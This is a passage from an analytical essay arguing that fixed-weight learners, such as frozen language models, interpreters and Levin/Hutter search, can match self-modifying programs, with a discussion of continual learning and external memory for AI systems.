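In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced the process in more detail in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They gave the models up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks, and then a new sentence to label. At the position of each label, the model's working state held both the label and the class of the sentence before it. When the new sentence arrived, other parts of the model worked out its class, found the labels stored with that class and copied them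 to the output.

To check this, Gao and Gao ran the model on pairs of inputs that differed in one place, and copied signals from one run into the other. When they changed a pleasant sentence into a complaint but kept its label, the model's answer shifted, and most of the shift passed through the signals that recorded the class. When they swapped in a different sentence of the same class, the answer barely shifted. A separate group of components pushed the answer away from whichever label came last. Disabling them made the model more confident on average, but biased it towards the last label.

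In the simple tasks that Gao and Gao studied, the model learns by storing examples and looking them up. It groups sentences by meaning instead of only matching words, and it could not have memorised what "foo" would stand for. These are reasons to count the process as learning, even though it is modest and close to Chollet's table of nearest matches. The study did not cover longer tasks or instructions, and models may handle those differently.

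Others describe the same ability as a change of weights that never takes place. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at the basic block of a Transformer. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context, and an ordinary network then processes the result. Let W be the weights of this network's first layer. For the latest word x, let A(x) be the output of the attention layer without the context, and A(C, x) its output with the context C. Dherin and colleagues proved that removing the context and adding the following change to W gives exactly the same output:

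ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

If W, A(x) and A(C, x) were single numbers, say 3, 2 and 2.5, the change to W would be 3 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.75. The first layer would then give the same output with the context and the original W (3 × 2.5 = 7.5) as without the context and with the changed W (3.75 × 2 = 7.5). In a real network, A(x) is a long list of numbers and W is a large grid. The change to W is rank one, which means that two lists of numbers determine the whole grid of changes. It is also the smallest change that has this effect on the layer.

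The formula requires A(x) to be nonzero. This version also assumes a single block without skip connections, the paths in real Transformers that carry signals past a layer. A more general version covers stacks of blocks with skip connections, but it also requires changing some added constants. In a test on a ten-layer Transformer, the outputs of the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

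The equivalence holds for any input, even in an untrained network with random weights, so it does not show that the model learns anything. Dherin and colleagues also point out that one can write any series of additions to W as a kind of gradient descent, so that resemblance is partly algebraic. Their better evidence for learning comes from an experiment with a Transformer trained on simple functions, in which the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes real training on the same examples would have made.

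The computer never calculates ΔW, and the stored weights are the same before and after the conversation, so a defender of premise 3 could not use this result as proof that language models modify their weights. The change also differs for each word x, so no single new set of weights would exactly replace the context, although Dherin and colleagues could approximate one. Counting this as self-modification would again require the loose reading, under which an untrained network that learns nothing would also modify itself.

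The theorem does help explain why fixed weights are less restrictive than they seem. Cotter and Conwell showed that changes in signals can substitute for changes in weights. Dherin and colleagues showed that changing a Transformer's context has the same effect on each output as a change of weights would.

### Tasks unlike the training data

If frozen models could learn only tasks that closely resemble their training data, they would be poor general learners. The evidence on this has changed quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring is harsh, since a system that needs ten times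 as many actions as a good human player gets 1% for that level, not 10%.

Some of the failures came from the training data. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games in which models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

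Other failures involved working state. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long context instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official settings, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new ones. The engineers changed the software around the model but not its weights.

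Newer models then did much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, in a setup that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though only with a special test setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Within a game, a model with fixed weights has to learn through its working state, but the improvement from one model to the next comes largely from developers training new weights.

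It is hard to tell how much of this progress would carry over to other unfamiliar tasks, because developers can train on similar puzzles once a test is public. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a private game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

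Studies of in-context learning suggest the same. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) cites findings that in-context learning fails when a model has not encountered a related type of task, and that training on more varied tasks helps with unfamiliar ones. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) notes that apparent success on a new kind of task may depend on whether the task fits structures from training. *CL-bench* (2026) found that several leading models can neglect or misapply information even when the input contains everything they need.

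Researchers can rarely be sure that a task is new to a commercial model, because developers seldom publish all their training data. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) concludes that experiments have to rely on reasonable stand-ins for novelty. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), for example, compares models' results in obscure programming languages with their results in common ones.

These limits are real, but fixed weights may not be their cause. A model that mistakes a new game for Breakout has learned the wrong expectations, and letting it change its own weights during the game could entrench the mistake as easily as correct it. Testing whether fixed weights are the cause would require comparing two otherwise similar systems, only one of which can change its weights while it plays.

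### The weights had to come from somewhere

One objection is that all these networks did change their weights earlier, during training. The LSTM that learns a Boolean function in ten steps first went through 800 passes of training, and a language model needs far more training. Gao and Gao examined versions of a language model saved at different stages of training. The model learned to copy a repeated label first and to choose a label by class last. A smaller model in the same family never learned to choose a label by class, and never learned the task.

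This shows that suitable weights are essential and that training is the usual way to get them, but not that the learner has to produce them by rewriting itself. In the 2001 experiments, the weights were changed by a separate training procedure, which Hochreiter and colleagues describe as fixed. Even if that procedure counts as part of the system, no code changed. The trained network can also keep learning after the training procedure stops.

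The weights don't have to come from training. Younger and Redd designed some parts of their optical networks by hand, and von Oswald and colleagues mathematically derived weights that carry out gradient descent. Gao and Gao found their filing system in trained models and also built it by hand.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a wide enough network with random, frozen weights can approximate any continuous function if only its biases, the constants added to each unit's input, are adjusted. In one experiment, a network handled seven image-sorting tasks with the same random weights and different biases for each task. The researchers set these biases through ordinary training, so the network did not learn by itself. But a bias has the same effect as a constant input signal, which another part of a network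 could in principle supply.

A better version of the objection is that the important part of learning to learn always needs a change of weights. One could argue this from the 2001 networks, which improved as learners only during training. The program with two numbers and GPT-3's improvement across tasks are direct counterexamples, though small ones. Cotter and Conwell's theorem suggests a larger one, because training a network on many tasks so that it learns faster is itself a learning algorithm that changes weights. If the theorem covers that algorithm too, a bigger network with fixed weights could approximate the whole process, with the smaller network's weights circulating inside it as signals. Such a network might be far too large to build, but that would not show that learners must modify themselves.

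## What self-modifying programs can do that fixed programs cannot

A network with fixed weights can imitate one that changes its weights, because it can hold the changing values as signals. More generally, a fixed program can imitate any self-modifying program. A universal Turing machine's rules never change, but if the program on its tape contains instructions to rewrite parts of itself, the machine makes those changes on the tape and then follows the new instructions. It gives the same output as the self-modifying program for every input, so self-modification does not let computers compute any additional functions. Reiter (1972) treats this as obvious in *On Self-Modifying Programs*.

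A fixed program can simulate a self-modifying learner. It then gives the same answers after the same examples, so it needs no more examples to learn a task. Any advantage of self-modification must lie in speed, memory, or how easily someone can find or write the program.

### Unrolling a program that changes itself

Reiter was mainly interested in how a program controls the order of its steps. He expected self-modification to allow forms of control quite unlike ordinary loops and branches, perhaps better suited to describing large intelligent systems. He also mentioned that AI researchers were continually speculating about the role of self-modification in learning. He studied it with flowcharts that do not specify what each operation does and in which some instructions can overwrite others.

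Suppose a self-modifying program runs a loop that performs operation A and then a test. The first time the test succeeds, another instruction replaces A with C, so every later pass performs C. A fixed flowchart can do the same with two copies of the loop, one containing A and the other C. It jumps to the second copy at the point where the self-modifying program would overwrite A. Reiter proved that this method works for every flowchart of his basic kind.

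The fixed version of a self-modifying program can be much larger. If ten instructions each have two possible versions, the code can take up to 2^10, or 1,024, forms, and a fixed flowchart may need a copy of an instruction for each form. A programmer would more likely store ten switches as data, each recording which version of an instruction is current, so the code can stay short and never change.

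The method fails if a program can keep adding new instructions to itself. Reiter's example repeats a test until the test fails, then performs A exactly as many times as it ran the test. It does this by adding another copy of "do A" to itself each time the test succeeds. No fixed flowchart of Reiter's kind can do this, because such a flowchart has nowhere to keep a count. But an ordinary program with one variable can count the tests, then count down as it performs A. The growing program's only advantage over the flowchart was that it could use its own code as memory.

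### The same speed, up to a constant

Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, worked out how much slower a fixed program can be when it imitates one that rewrites itself. They compared two idealised computers, each with an unlimited row of numbered registers that can hold any whole number. The random access machine keeps its program outside the registers, where nothing can change it. The stored-program machine keeps its program in the registers with its data, so it can overwrite its own instructions.

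The fixed program has indirect addressing, which the stored-program machine lacks. With indirect addressing, a single instruction can read the number 7 from register 20 and then fetch the contents of register 7. The stored-program machine can only use addresses that appear in its instructions, so it has to change an instruction instead.

Cook and Reckhow showed how to do this in five instructions. LOD puts a given number into the accumulator, where the machine does its arithmetic. ADD adds the contents of a register to the accumulator, and STO copies the accumulator into a register. Each instruction takes up two registers, one for the operation's code number and one for the number that follows it. Suppose register 20 holds 7, register 7 holds 42, and the five instructions start at register 100:

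| Registers | Instruction | Numbers stored there | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 101 | LOD 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 102, 103 | ADD 20 | 2, 20 | 7 |
| 104, 105 | STO 109 | 4, 109 | 7 |
| 106, 107 | LOD 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 108, 109 | ADD 0, now changed to ADD 7 | 2, 7 | 42 |

The third instruction writes 7 into register 109, which holds the second half of the last instruction. By the time the machine reaches that instruction, "ADD 0" has become "ADD 7", so the machine fetches the 42. With indirect addressing, the 7 can stay in register 20 as data, and no instruction has to change.

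Cook and Reckhow then proved that random access machines and stored-program machines are about equally fast at recognising a set, which means correctly deciding whether each input belongs to it. For any function T(n) that is at least n, where n is the length of the input, a random access machine can recognise a set in time O(T(n)) if and only if a stored-program machine can. O(T(n)) means at most some constant multiple of T(n).

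The fixed program imitates a stored-program machine by acting as an interpreter. It keeps a copy of the machine's whole memory in an array and repeats a short loop that reads the code number at the current position and the number after it, moves the position forward by two, and carries out the instruction. If the imitated program overwrites one of its instructions, the loop changes that entry in the array and reads the new entry when it next gets there. The stored-program machine imitates the fixed program by replacing each of the fixed program's instructions with at most six of its own, and it handles indirect addresses with the trick in the table.

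If the interpreter needs 30 steps for each instruction, a run of a million instructions takes 30 million steps, and the ratio stays the same for longer runs. By comparison, Cook and Reckhow's bound for moving a program from a random access machine to a multitape Turing machine allows the running time to be squared, so a million steps could become a trillion.

### Results that seem to disagree

In *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (1982, first published in 1964), Elgot and Robinson proved that certain programs are strictly more powerful if they may modify the addresses in their instructions. Their theorems cover "finitely determined" instructions, which are roughly those that involve only a fixed, finite set of registers. For example, a fixed program of ten instructions that each name one register can reach at most ten registers, however long its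 input is, but it could reach any number if it could change the addresses. Cook and Reckhow gave their fixed program indirect addressing so that it could also reach any number of registers.

Cook and Reckhow's stored-program machine resembles some that the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis described in 1971. Hartmanis proved that some functions have optimal programs, meaning that no other program is faster by any constant factor, and that these programs must modify themselves. This does not contradict Cook and Reckhow's theorem, which uses O notation and so ignores constant factors. If the best self-modifying program took 2n steps and the best fixed one took 3n, Hartmanis would count the difference, but both would run in time O(n).

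Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig (1992), in *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs*, found a difference between self-modifying and fixed programs on a simple task. The program has to copy a block of N words to another part of memory, and it gets the two starting addresses only when it begins to run. Loading and storing every word takes 2N steps, so the two kinds of program can differ only in how many extra steps they need.

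The machine has an index register, whose contents it adds to the address in an instruction. The program can work through a whole block with the same instruction by increasing the index. But a fixed program with only one index register has to keep switching it between the two blocks. It can delay a switch by loading a few words into its other registers first, but those soon fill up. Mehlhorn and colleagues proved that a fixed program with r registers needs at least N/(8r²) extra steps for large blocks. With four registers, this is N/128 extra steps, for a total of at least 2.0078N.

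The self-modifying program starts by writing the starting addresses of the two blocks into its copying instructions. It then needs only one index register, to hold the distance from the start of either block. The program writes c pairs of load and store instructions and adds three steps to check whether it has finished. If c is 400, it copies 400 words in 803 steps, so copying N words takes 2.0075N steps, plus a constant for writing the instructions.

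For a block of ten million words, the self-modifying program provably saves about 3,100 steps out of 20 million, and it must first write 800 instructions. With more pairs, the saving could approach 0.4%. The actual saving may be larger, since 2.0078N is only a lower limit on the steps the fixed program needs. A second index register removes the advantage. With c again at 400, a fixed program with two index registers finishes in 2.005N + 4 steps, faster than the self-modifying program.

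Mehlhorn and colleagues called their result "quite weak", because the proof works only if loading or storing a word has a very limited effect on the processor. The result still shows that the choice between fixed and modifiable code can affect speed. But here, as in Elgot and Robinson's case, self-modification mainly makes up for a missing way of addressing memory. None of these theorems describes a task that only a self-modifying program could learn.

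### Searching through every program

So far, the fixed program has had a particular self-modifying program to imitate. A general problem solver usually has no such program to copy, because nobody knows in advance which program will solve the problem. One fixed method for such cases is Levin search, also called universal search. Leonid Levin devised it in the early 1970s for problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a proof of a theorem or the factors of a number. Schmidhuber and colleagues later made it adaptive.

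The search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever they produce. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a simple variant in which the first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second step of those that remain, and so on. The order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. In Levin's version, a program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If some program of l bits finds the solution in T steps, including the check, the whole search takes at most

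2^l × T

steps. If a program of 20 bits would need 1,000 steps, the search takes at most about a billion. For a program of 100 bits, the limit is about 10^33.

The factor by which the search can be slower than the successful program depends on the program's length, not on the size of the problem. If a harder problem of the same type takes that program a million times as long, the search also takes at most a million times as long. The search also runs self-modifying programs, so they can beat it by no more than this factor.

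### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter replaced the large factor with 5. His procedure starts with some program or formal specification that defines the problem, and it looks for faster programs that provably give the same results. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, the main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs. Three routines run side by side:

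- Routine A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and looks for any which show that a program p solves the problem and never takes longer than some bound t_p(x) on an input x. It adds each such program to a list.
- Routine B, also with 10%, calculates the bounds of the listed programs for the current input and notes which is lowest.
- Routine C has the other 80%. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting again with whichever program now looks fastest. It stops when a program finishes.

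Hutter proved that, for every program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

The 5 comes from the way routine C works. Its restarts can use up to four times as many steps as the bound allows for p, and it has only 80% of the computer's time, so the total is 4 / 0.8 = 5 times the bound. The other two constants depend on p but not on x:

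d_p = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program for t_p)

c_p = 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × O(length of the proof squared)

The second term of the bound is often small for large inputs, since many time bounds are simple formulas that are quick to calculate. The constant c_p, which covers the search for the proof, is the same for every input, so it matters less as the problems get harder.

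One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps by the ordinary method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes some constant times n^2.81 steps. Given only the ordinary method, Hutter's procedure will eventually find Strassen's, and for large enough tables its total running time is little more than five times the bound for Strassen's method. The same would be true of any faster methods with suitable proofs, including methods nobody has discovered yet.

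The guarantee covers only programs with proofs. Hutter needs this restriction because some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. He adds that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Nobody can prove the procedure correct within its own proof system, a point he credits to Peter van Emde Boas, so a copy of the procedure would never appear on its own list.

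The constants are enormous. A proof of 1,000 bits, only a line and a half of ordinary text, makes c_p larger than 10^300 steps. Hutter describes the work as partly a warning against O notation, because it can hide constants this large.

### AIXI

Levin's and Hutter's methods both require a clearly stated problem, but AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, needs only rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes it as a solution to the problem of AI given unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it will learn along the way. AIXI applies this same rule throughout, and only the history of actions, observations and rewards changes.

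Suppose there are only two possible environments, each with two buttons. In the first, which has a weight of 2/3, the left button gives a reward of 1 on every press and the right gives nothing. In the second, which has a weight of 1/3, the buttons are reversed. The agent has ten presses. If it starts with the left button, its expected total reward is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 9, or about 9.67, because a wrong first press loses a reward of 1 but reveals which button to use. If it starts with the right button, the expected total is about 9.33. The agent therefore presses left first and switches if it gets no reward.

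According to *Universal Intelligence*, the Legg-Hutter measure comes from an earlier ranking of agents in which AIXI comes first. So if generality means success in many environments, no self-modifying agent is more general than AIXI, which is a fixed rule. Hutter also argues that AIXI can learn how to learn from a teacher's examples, although it has no separate learning procedure to improve.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no program can even approximate AIXI by repeatedly revising its answer and eventually settling on the right one. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program can keep refining its estimates of the two values without ever finding out whether they are equal. Such an approximation does exist for an agent that only has to come within a small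 margin of the best possible result, provided the value of future rewards is defined suitably. But nobody can tell when the approximation has run for long enough.

Hutter's AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Before every action, it runs each program up to length l for a time t and follows the one with the highest estimate of its own performance. It accepts only programs that it can prove never overestimate their performance. AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent with the same limits on length and time, but each action takes about t × 2^l steps. For programs of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, 2^l has more than 2,400 digits.

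AIXI is therefore weaker evidence than Cook and Reckhow's theorem. It shows that the idea of a maximally general agent does not include changing its own rules, but no one could use AIXI itself. Hutter's model also leaves out part of the question because it treats the agent and its environment as separate machines that exchange messages but cannot access or change each other's working memory. Nothing AIXI does can change AIXI, whereas a real system runs on hardware that is part of its environment.

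*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related limit of the result that AIXI is optimal. AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. The result does not cover such worlds, and it cannot show whether an agent would gain by rewriting its own code or improving its own hardware.

### Whether the constants favour self-modification

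A defender of premise 3 could object that a method that takes 10^300 steps to get started cannot compete with a system that rewrites itself and works today. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* acknowledges that such constants "plague most results" and calls for a search for "natural" universal machines that might determine their values.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022), he points out that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove theorems that had no counterpart in their ancestors' lives. He concludes that people must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. In universal search, each wasted bit in a program's description doubles the time, so such a method would need a very economical language for programs. Levin suspects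 that the human sense of what is neat or cumbersome reflects such a language.

He admits that this is only a feeling. Formally, his question is whether every algorithm for a complete search problem (one to which all other search problems reduce) has a rival that is ten times as fast on infinitely many cases. The human example is also hard to interpret, because a mathematician starts with years of training and centuries of other people's results, and some of the speed may come from that knowledge rather than from the brain's built-in method.

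Knowledge can reduce the constants without any change to the search rule. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) traces this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who noticed that past solutions allow shorter descriptions of new ones. If a new problem needs a 100-bit program, but 60 of those bits describe a component of an earlier solution, the search may need to find only about 40 bits, which would make it 2^60 (about a billion billion) times as fast. Achille and Soatto proved a general version, in which the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information the training data share with the solution.

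A search can simply store earlier solutions as data that its candidate programs can read. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a method based on this idea. The method solves problems one after another, and its search includes programs that adapt and reuse what it has already learned. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also rewrite the searcher, which may reduce the constants, but only after the original search has found a first rewrite.

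The objection also confuses two kinds of constant. The constants in Levin's and Hutter's theorems are huge because the methods start with no knowledge of which program will work. A self-modifying system that started with equally little knowledge would have to search for good rewrites, and its constants could easily be as large. The constant in Cook and Reckhow's theorem measures the slowdown from keeping the code fixed, which is modest. An efficient self-modifying learner could run on a fixed interpreter with only that slowdown.

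### The program inside the interpreter

The other objection is that the interpreter only hides the self-modification. The program it runs still rewrites itself, and the designers may know no more about that program than if it ran directly on the hardware. This objection seems right. The theorem about universal machines therefore does not refute premise 4, because someone can understand an interpreter perfectly without knowing what the program inside it will do.

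But the objection weakens premise 3. Accepting it means conceding that the lower-level code can stay fixed, so a defender has to say at which level a general system must modify itself. The natural answer is whichever level contains the rules of learning. Hutter notes a similar difficulty in AIXI, where someone could supply a special-purpose algorithm as the first input. He thinks it would be cheating to claim that such an agent contained no special-purpose algorithms, and he calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

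A fixed program can also replace a self-modifying one without containing a self-modifying program. Indirect addressing fetches the 42 without changing an instruction at any level. Reiter's unrolled flowchart contains all the versions of the loop from the start, and his growing program is equivalent to one that counts. These fixed programs do the same job in another way, so a job doesn't necessarily require self-modification just because a self-modifying program does it. Simulation is still the general method, though, and there may be no known simpler fixed equivalent for a complicated self-modifying learner.

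### What the theorems leave open

A modest constant-factor speedup can still matter in practice, which is why programmers use just-in-time compilers. For a robot, it could determine whether it reacts in time. Hutter points out that a robot that starts with no built-in abilities may drain its battery before it learns that it has to recharge. A robot's designer would care about a 30-fold difference in running time, which O notation ignores.

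The theorems also don't address how people find programs. Every self-modifying learner has a fixed equivalent, but engineers might find good learners more easily by letting a system experiment with its own code. Reiter's suggestion that self-modification could be a convenient way to describe intelligent systems is a weaker claim than premise 3. No theorem about simulation rules it out, so experiments with real systems would have to settle it.

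Achille and Soatto's work shows that speed matters to this question because a system has to learn only when time is short. With unlimited time and a way to check solutions, a computer can find them by brute force without learning anything. Achille and Soatto compare such a system to a savant, who solves problems without gaining any insight that applies elsewhere. Results that ignore time, such as those about AIXI, therefore leave out the main reason to learn. Achille and Soatto's theorems focus on time, but they apply mainly to tasks with a reliable way to check the answer, while most real problems also require the system to work out what counts as a good answer.

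Real systems also have limited memory, unlike the machines in the theorems. Cook and Reckhow's machines have unlimited registers, so the fixed program always has room to store whatever the self-modifying one would have written into its code. A frozen language model can use changes to its working state in place of changes to its weights only if that state is large enough, and only for as long as it lasts.

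## Whether a general system needs lasting change

A frozen language model can learn a good deal within a conversation, but its context is limited and doesn't carry over to the next conversation. This suggests a weaker and more practical version of premise 3. Perhaps a general system never has to rewrite its code but does have to make lasting changes to itself as it learns. Researchers call this continual learning, which means improving through experience during use as well as during training.

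The case against frozen models rests on three claims:

- The world contains more than any training run can cover.
- A context is finite.
- What a model learns in context is lost when the session ends.

Few people would dispute that training cannot cover everything a system will need to know. Training data stop at some date, and much of what people know at work was never written down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that developers cannot simulate some skills well enough to train them, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A model can attempt the same programming task a thousand times from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company.

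Contexts have grown but are still limited. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could hold about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. An office worker who reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day would go through 5 million in six months (about 125 working days), not counting anything else seen or heard. Models also tend to use a long context less well than a short one.

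However, what a model learns in context isn't lost if something outside the model keeps a record of it. The three claims therefore support the conclusion that some part of a general system must change in a lasting way, but they don't show that this part has to be the weights, let alone the code.

### A person who cannot form new memories

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model similarly has only what it learned during training and what is in its current context.

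The best-known patient was Henry Molaison. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated his epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure needed for new memories, from both sides of his brain. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the results in 1957. Molaison scored 112 on an intelligence test, up from 104 before the operation. He could hold a conversation and follow instructions, but he forgot new events within minutes.

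At any given moment, Molaison could understand and work on a wide range of unfamiliar problems, so it would be odd to say that the operation made him a narrow intelligence. Over a lifetime he was much more limited, because he could not build on last week's experience, as most jobs require. So a system seems to need new lasting memories of facts and events to be general over a lifetime, but not to be general at a given moment.

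Molaison differs from a frozen model because his brain kept changing. Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having done it before. He could keep a new skill but not a new fact. A frozen model that saves notes has nearly the opposite limitation. It can keep any fact it writes down, but may struggle to keep a skill that is hard to put into words.

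### Scores for lasting memory

Hendrycks and colleagues also use the word "amnesia". Their test of long-term memory storage includes recalling the name of someone the system met the day before and applying a format it learned earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this test. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still be severely limited.

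*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a 2025 reanalysis, goes further by using averages in which strengths cannot make up for weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but the paper puts their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, at only 1.9. A zero for memory storage lowers a total score in the same way. This may be a fair way to judge a system that has to work for years, but it seems too harsh as a measure of generality at a given moment, since Molaison would also score very badly.

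Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and searchable databases as "contortions" that hide the missing ability. They argue that long contexts take too much computation and will not be enough for tasks that last days or weeks, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. But their definition concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that reliably used its notes to recall a name it learned yesterday should get credit for remembering it.

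*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, measures whether experience improves later work. It gives models long series of related tasks in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. The model gets more reward for using fewer queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

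Each system does the tasks twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh every time. Its gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience brings:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. Models often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, and they learned almost nothing on the disease studies.

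These results show real but limited learning without any change to the weights. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changed its weights, so the results don't show whether doing so would have worked better. Developers have released stronger models since then.

### What the leading models do in use

The leading models of late 2026 apparently do not change their weights while people use them. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static". In December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* reported that the reasoning models companies use do not learn continuously. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes current continual learning as scaffolds putting stored text into the context at the right moment. These sources agree, but they are general descriptions, not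 developers' statements about particular models.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that OpenAI's Astra can usefully edit the weights of language models. This doesn't mean that Astra edits its own weights while answering a user.

Developers have reasons to keep weights fixed. Users could teach a model bad behaviour, deliberately or by accident. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in use is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time. Safety reviews and other tests cover one particular set of weights, and no longer strictly apply once those weights change. An IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* makes the same point about trust, saying that people expect a model that worked yesterday to work today.

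Models can do a great deal under this restriction. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work, as is normal, then even some of the hardest intellectual tasks do not require lasting changes to weights.

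Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though, because a proof can be written down in full and a computer can check each step. Tech.eu cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives in which 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any benefit to their organisation's earnings. One proposed explanation is that models never learn the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. However, the article is about a start-up that sells a remedy for that problem, and many other things could explain the gap.

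### Notes that the model reads back

The simplest remedy is external memory, which works in four steps:

1. After a task, the model or its scaffold writes down what seems worth keeping.
2. Ordinary software stores the entry outside the model.
3. When a new task arrives, the software searches for relevant entries.
4. It copies them into the context, and the frozen model reads them.

Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with a memory system called Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant entries at each step, and found a gain of 20.2%. The same model gained 20.1% with the whole history in its context. The margins of error are about six and nine points respectively, so the two gains are effectively equal. Another system, ACE, which keeps a growing set of lessons, produced a gain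 of only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as Mem0.

External memory changes only data, but the way a system manages that data can also improve. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes two loops. The inner loop updates the system's notes, while the outer loop uses task results to revise the rules for writing, finding and discarding them. A frozen model with both loops could get better at learning from its experience, which is learning to learn in the wide sense.

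The stored text can also be a set of instructions. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program repeatedly revised a frozen model's instructions and kept the versions that produced the best forecasts. At first, the model forecast no better than a rule that repeats last season's values, but by the end it was the strongest single method in the comparison. With instructions of up to 1,000 words, nearly all the improvement came in the first round of revision. The tests covered only one family of forecasting problems.

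### Changing weights during use

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for the task in front of it. On a puzzle with coloured grids, for example, it goes as follows:

1. The system receives a few solved examples.
2. It makes more examples by rotating, reflecting or resizing the grids.
3. It trains on these for a short time, usually changing only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.
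4. The adjusted model attempts the new puzzle, and the system usually discards the adjustment afterwards.

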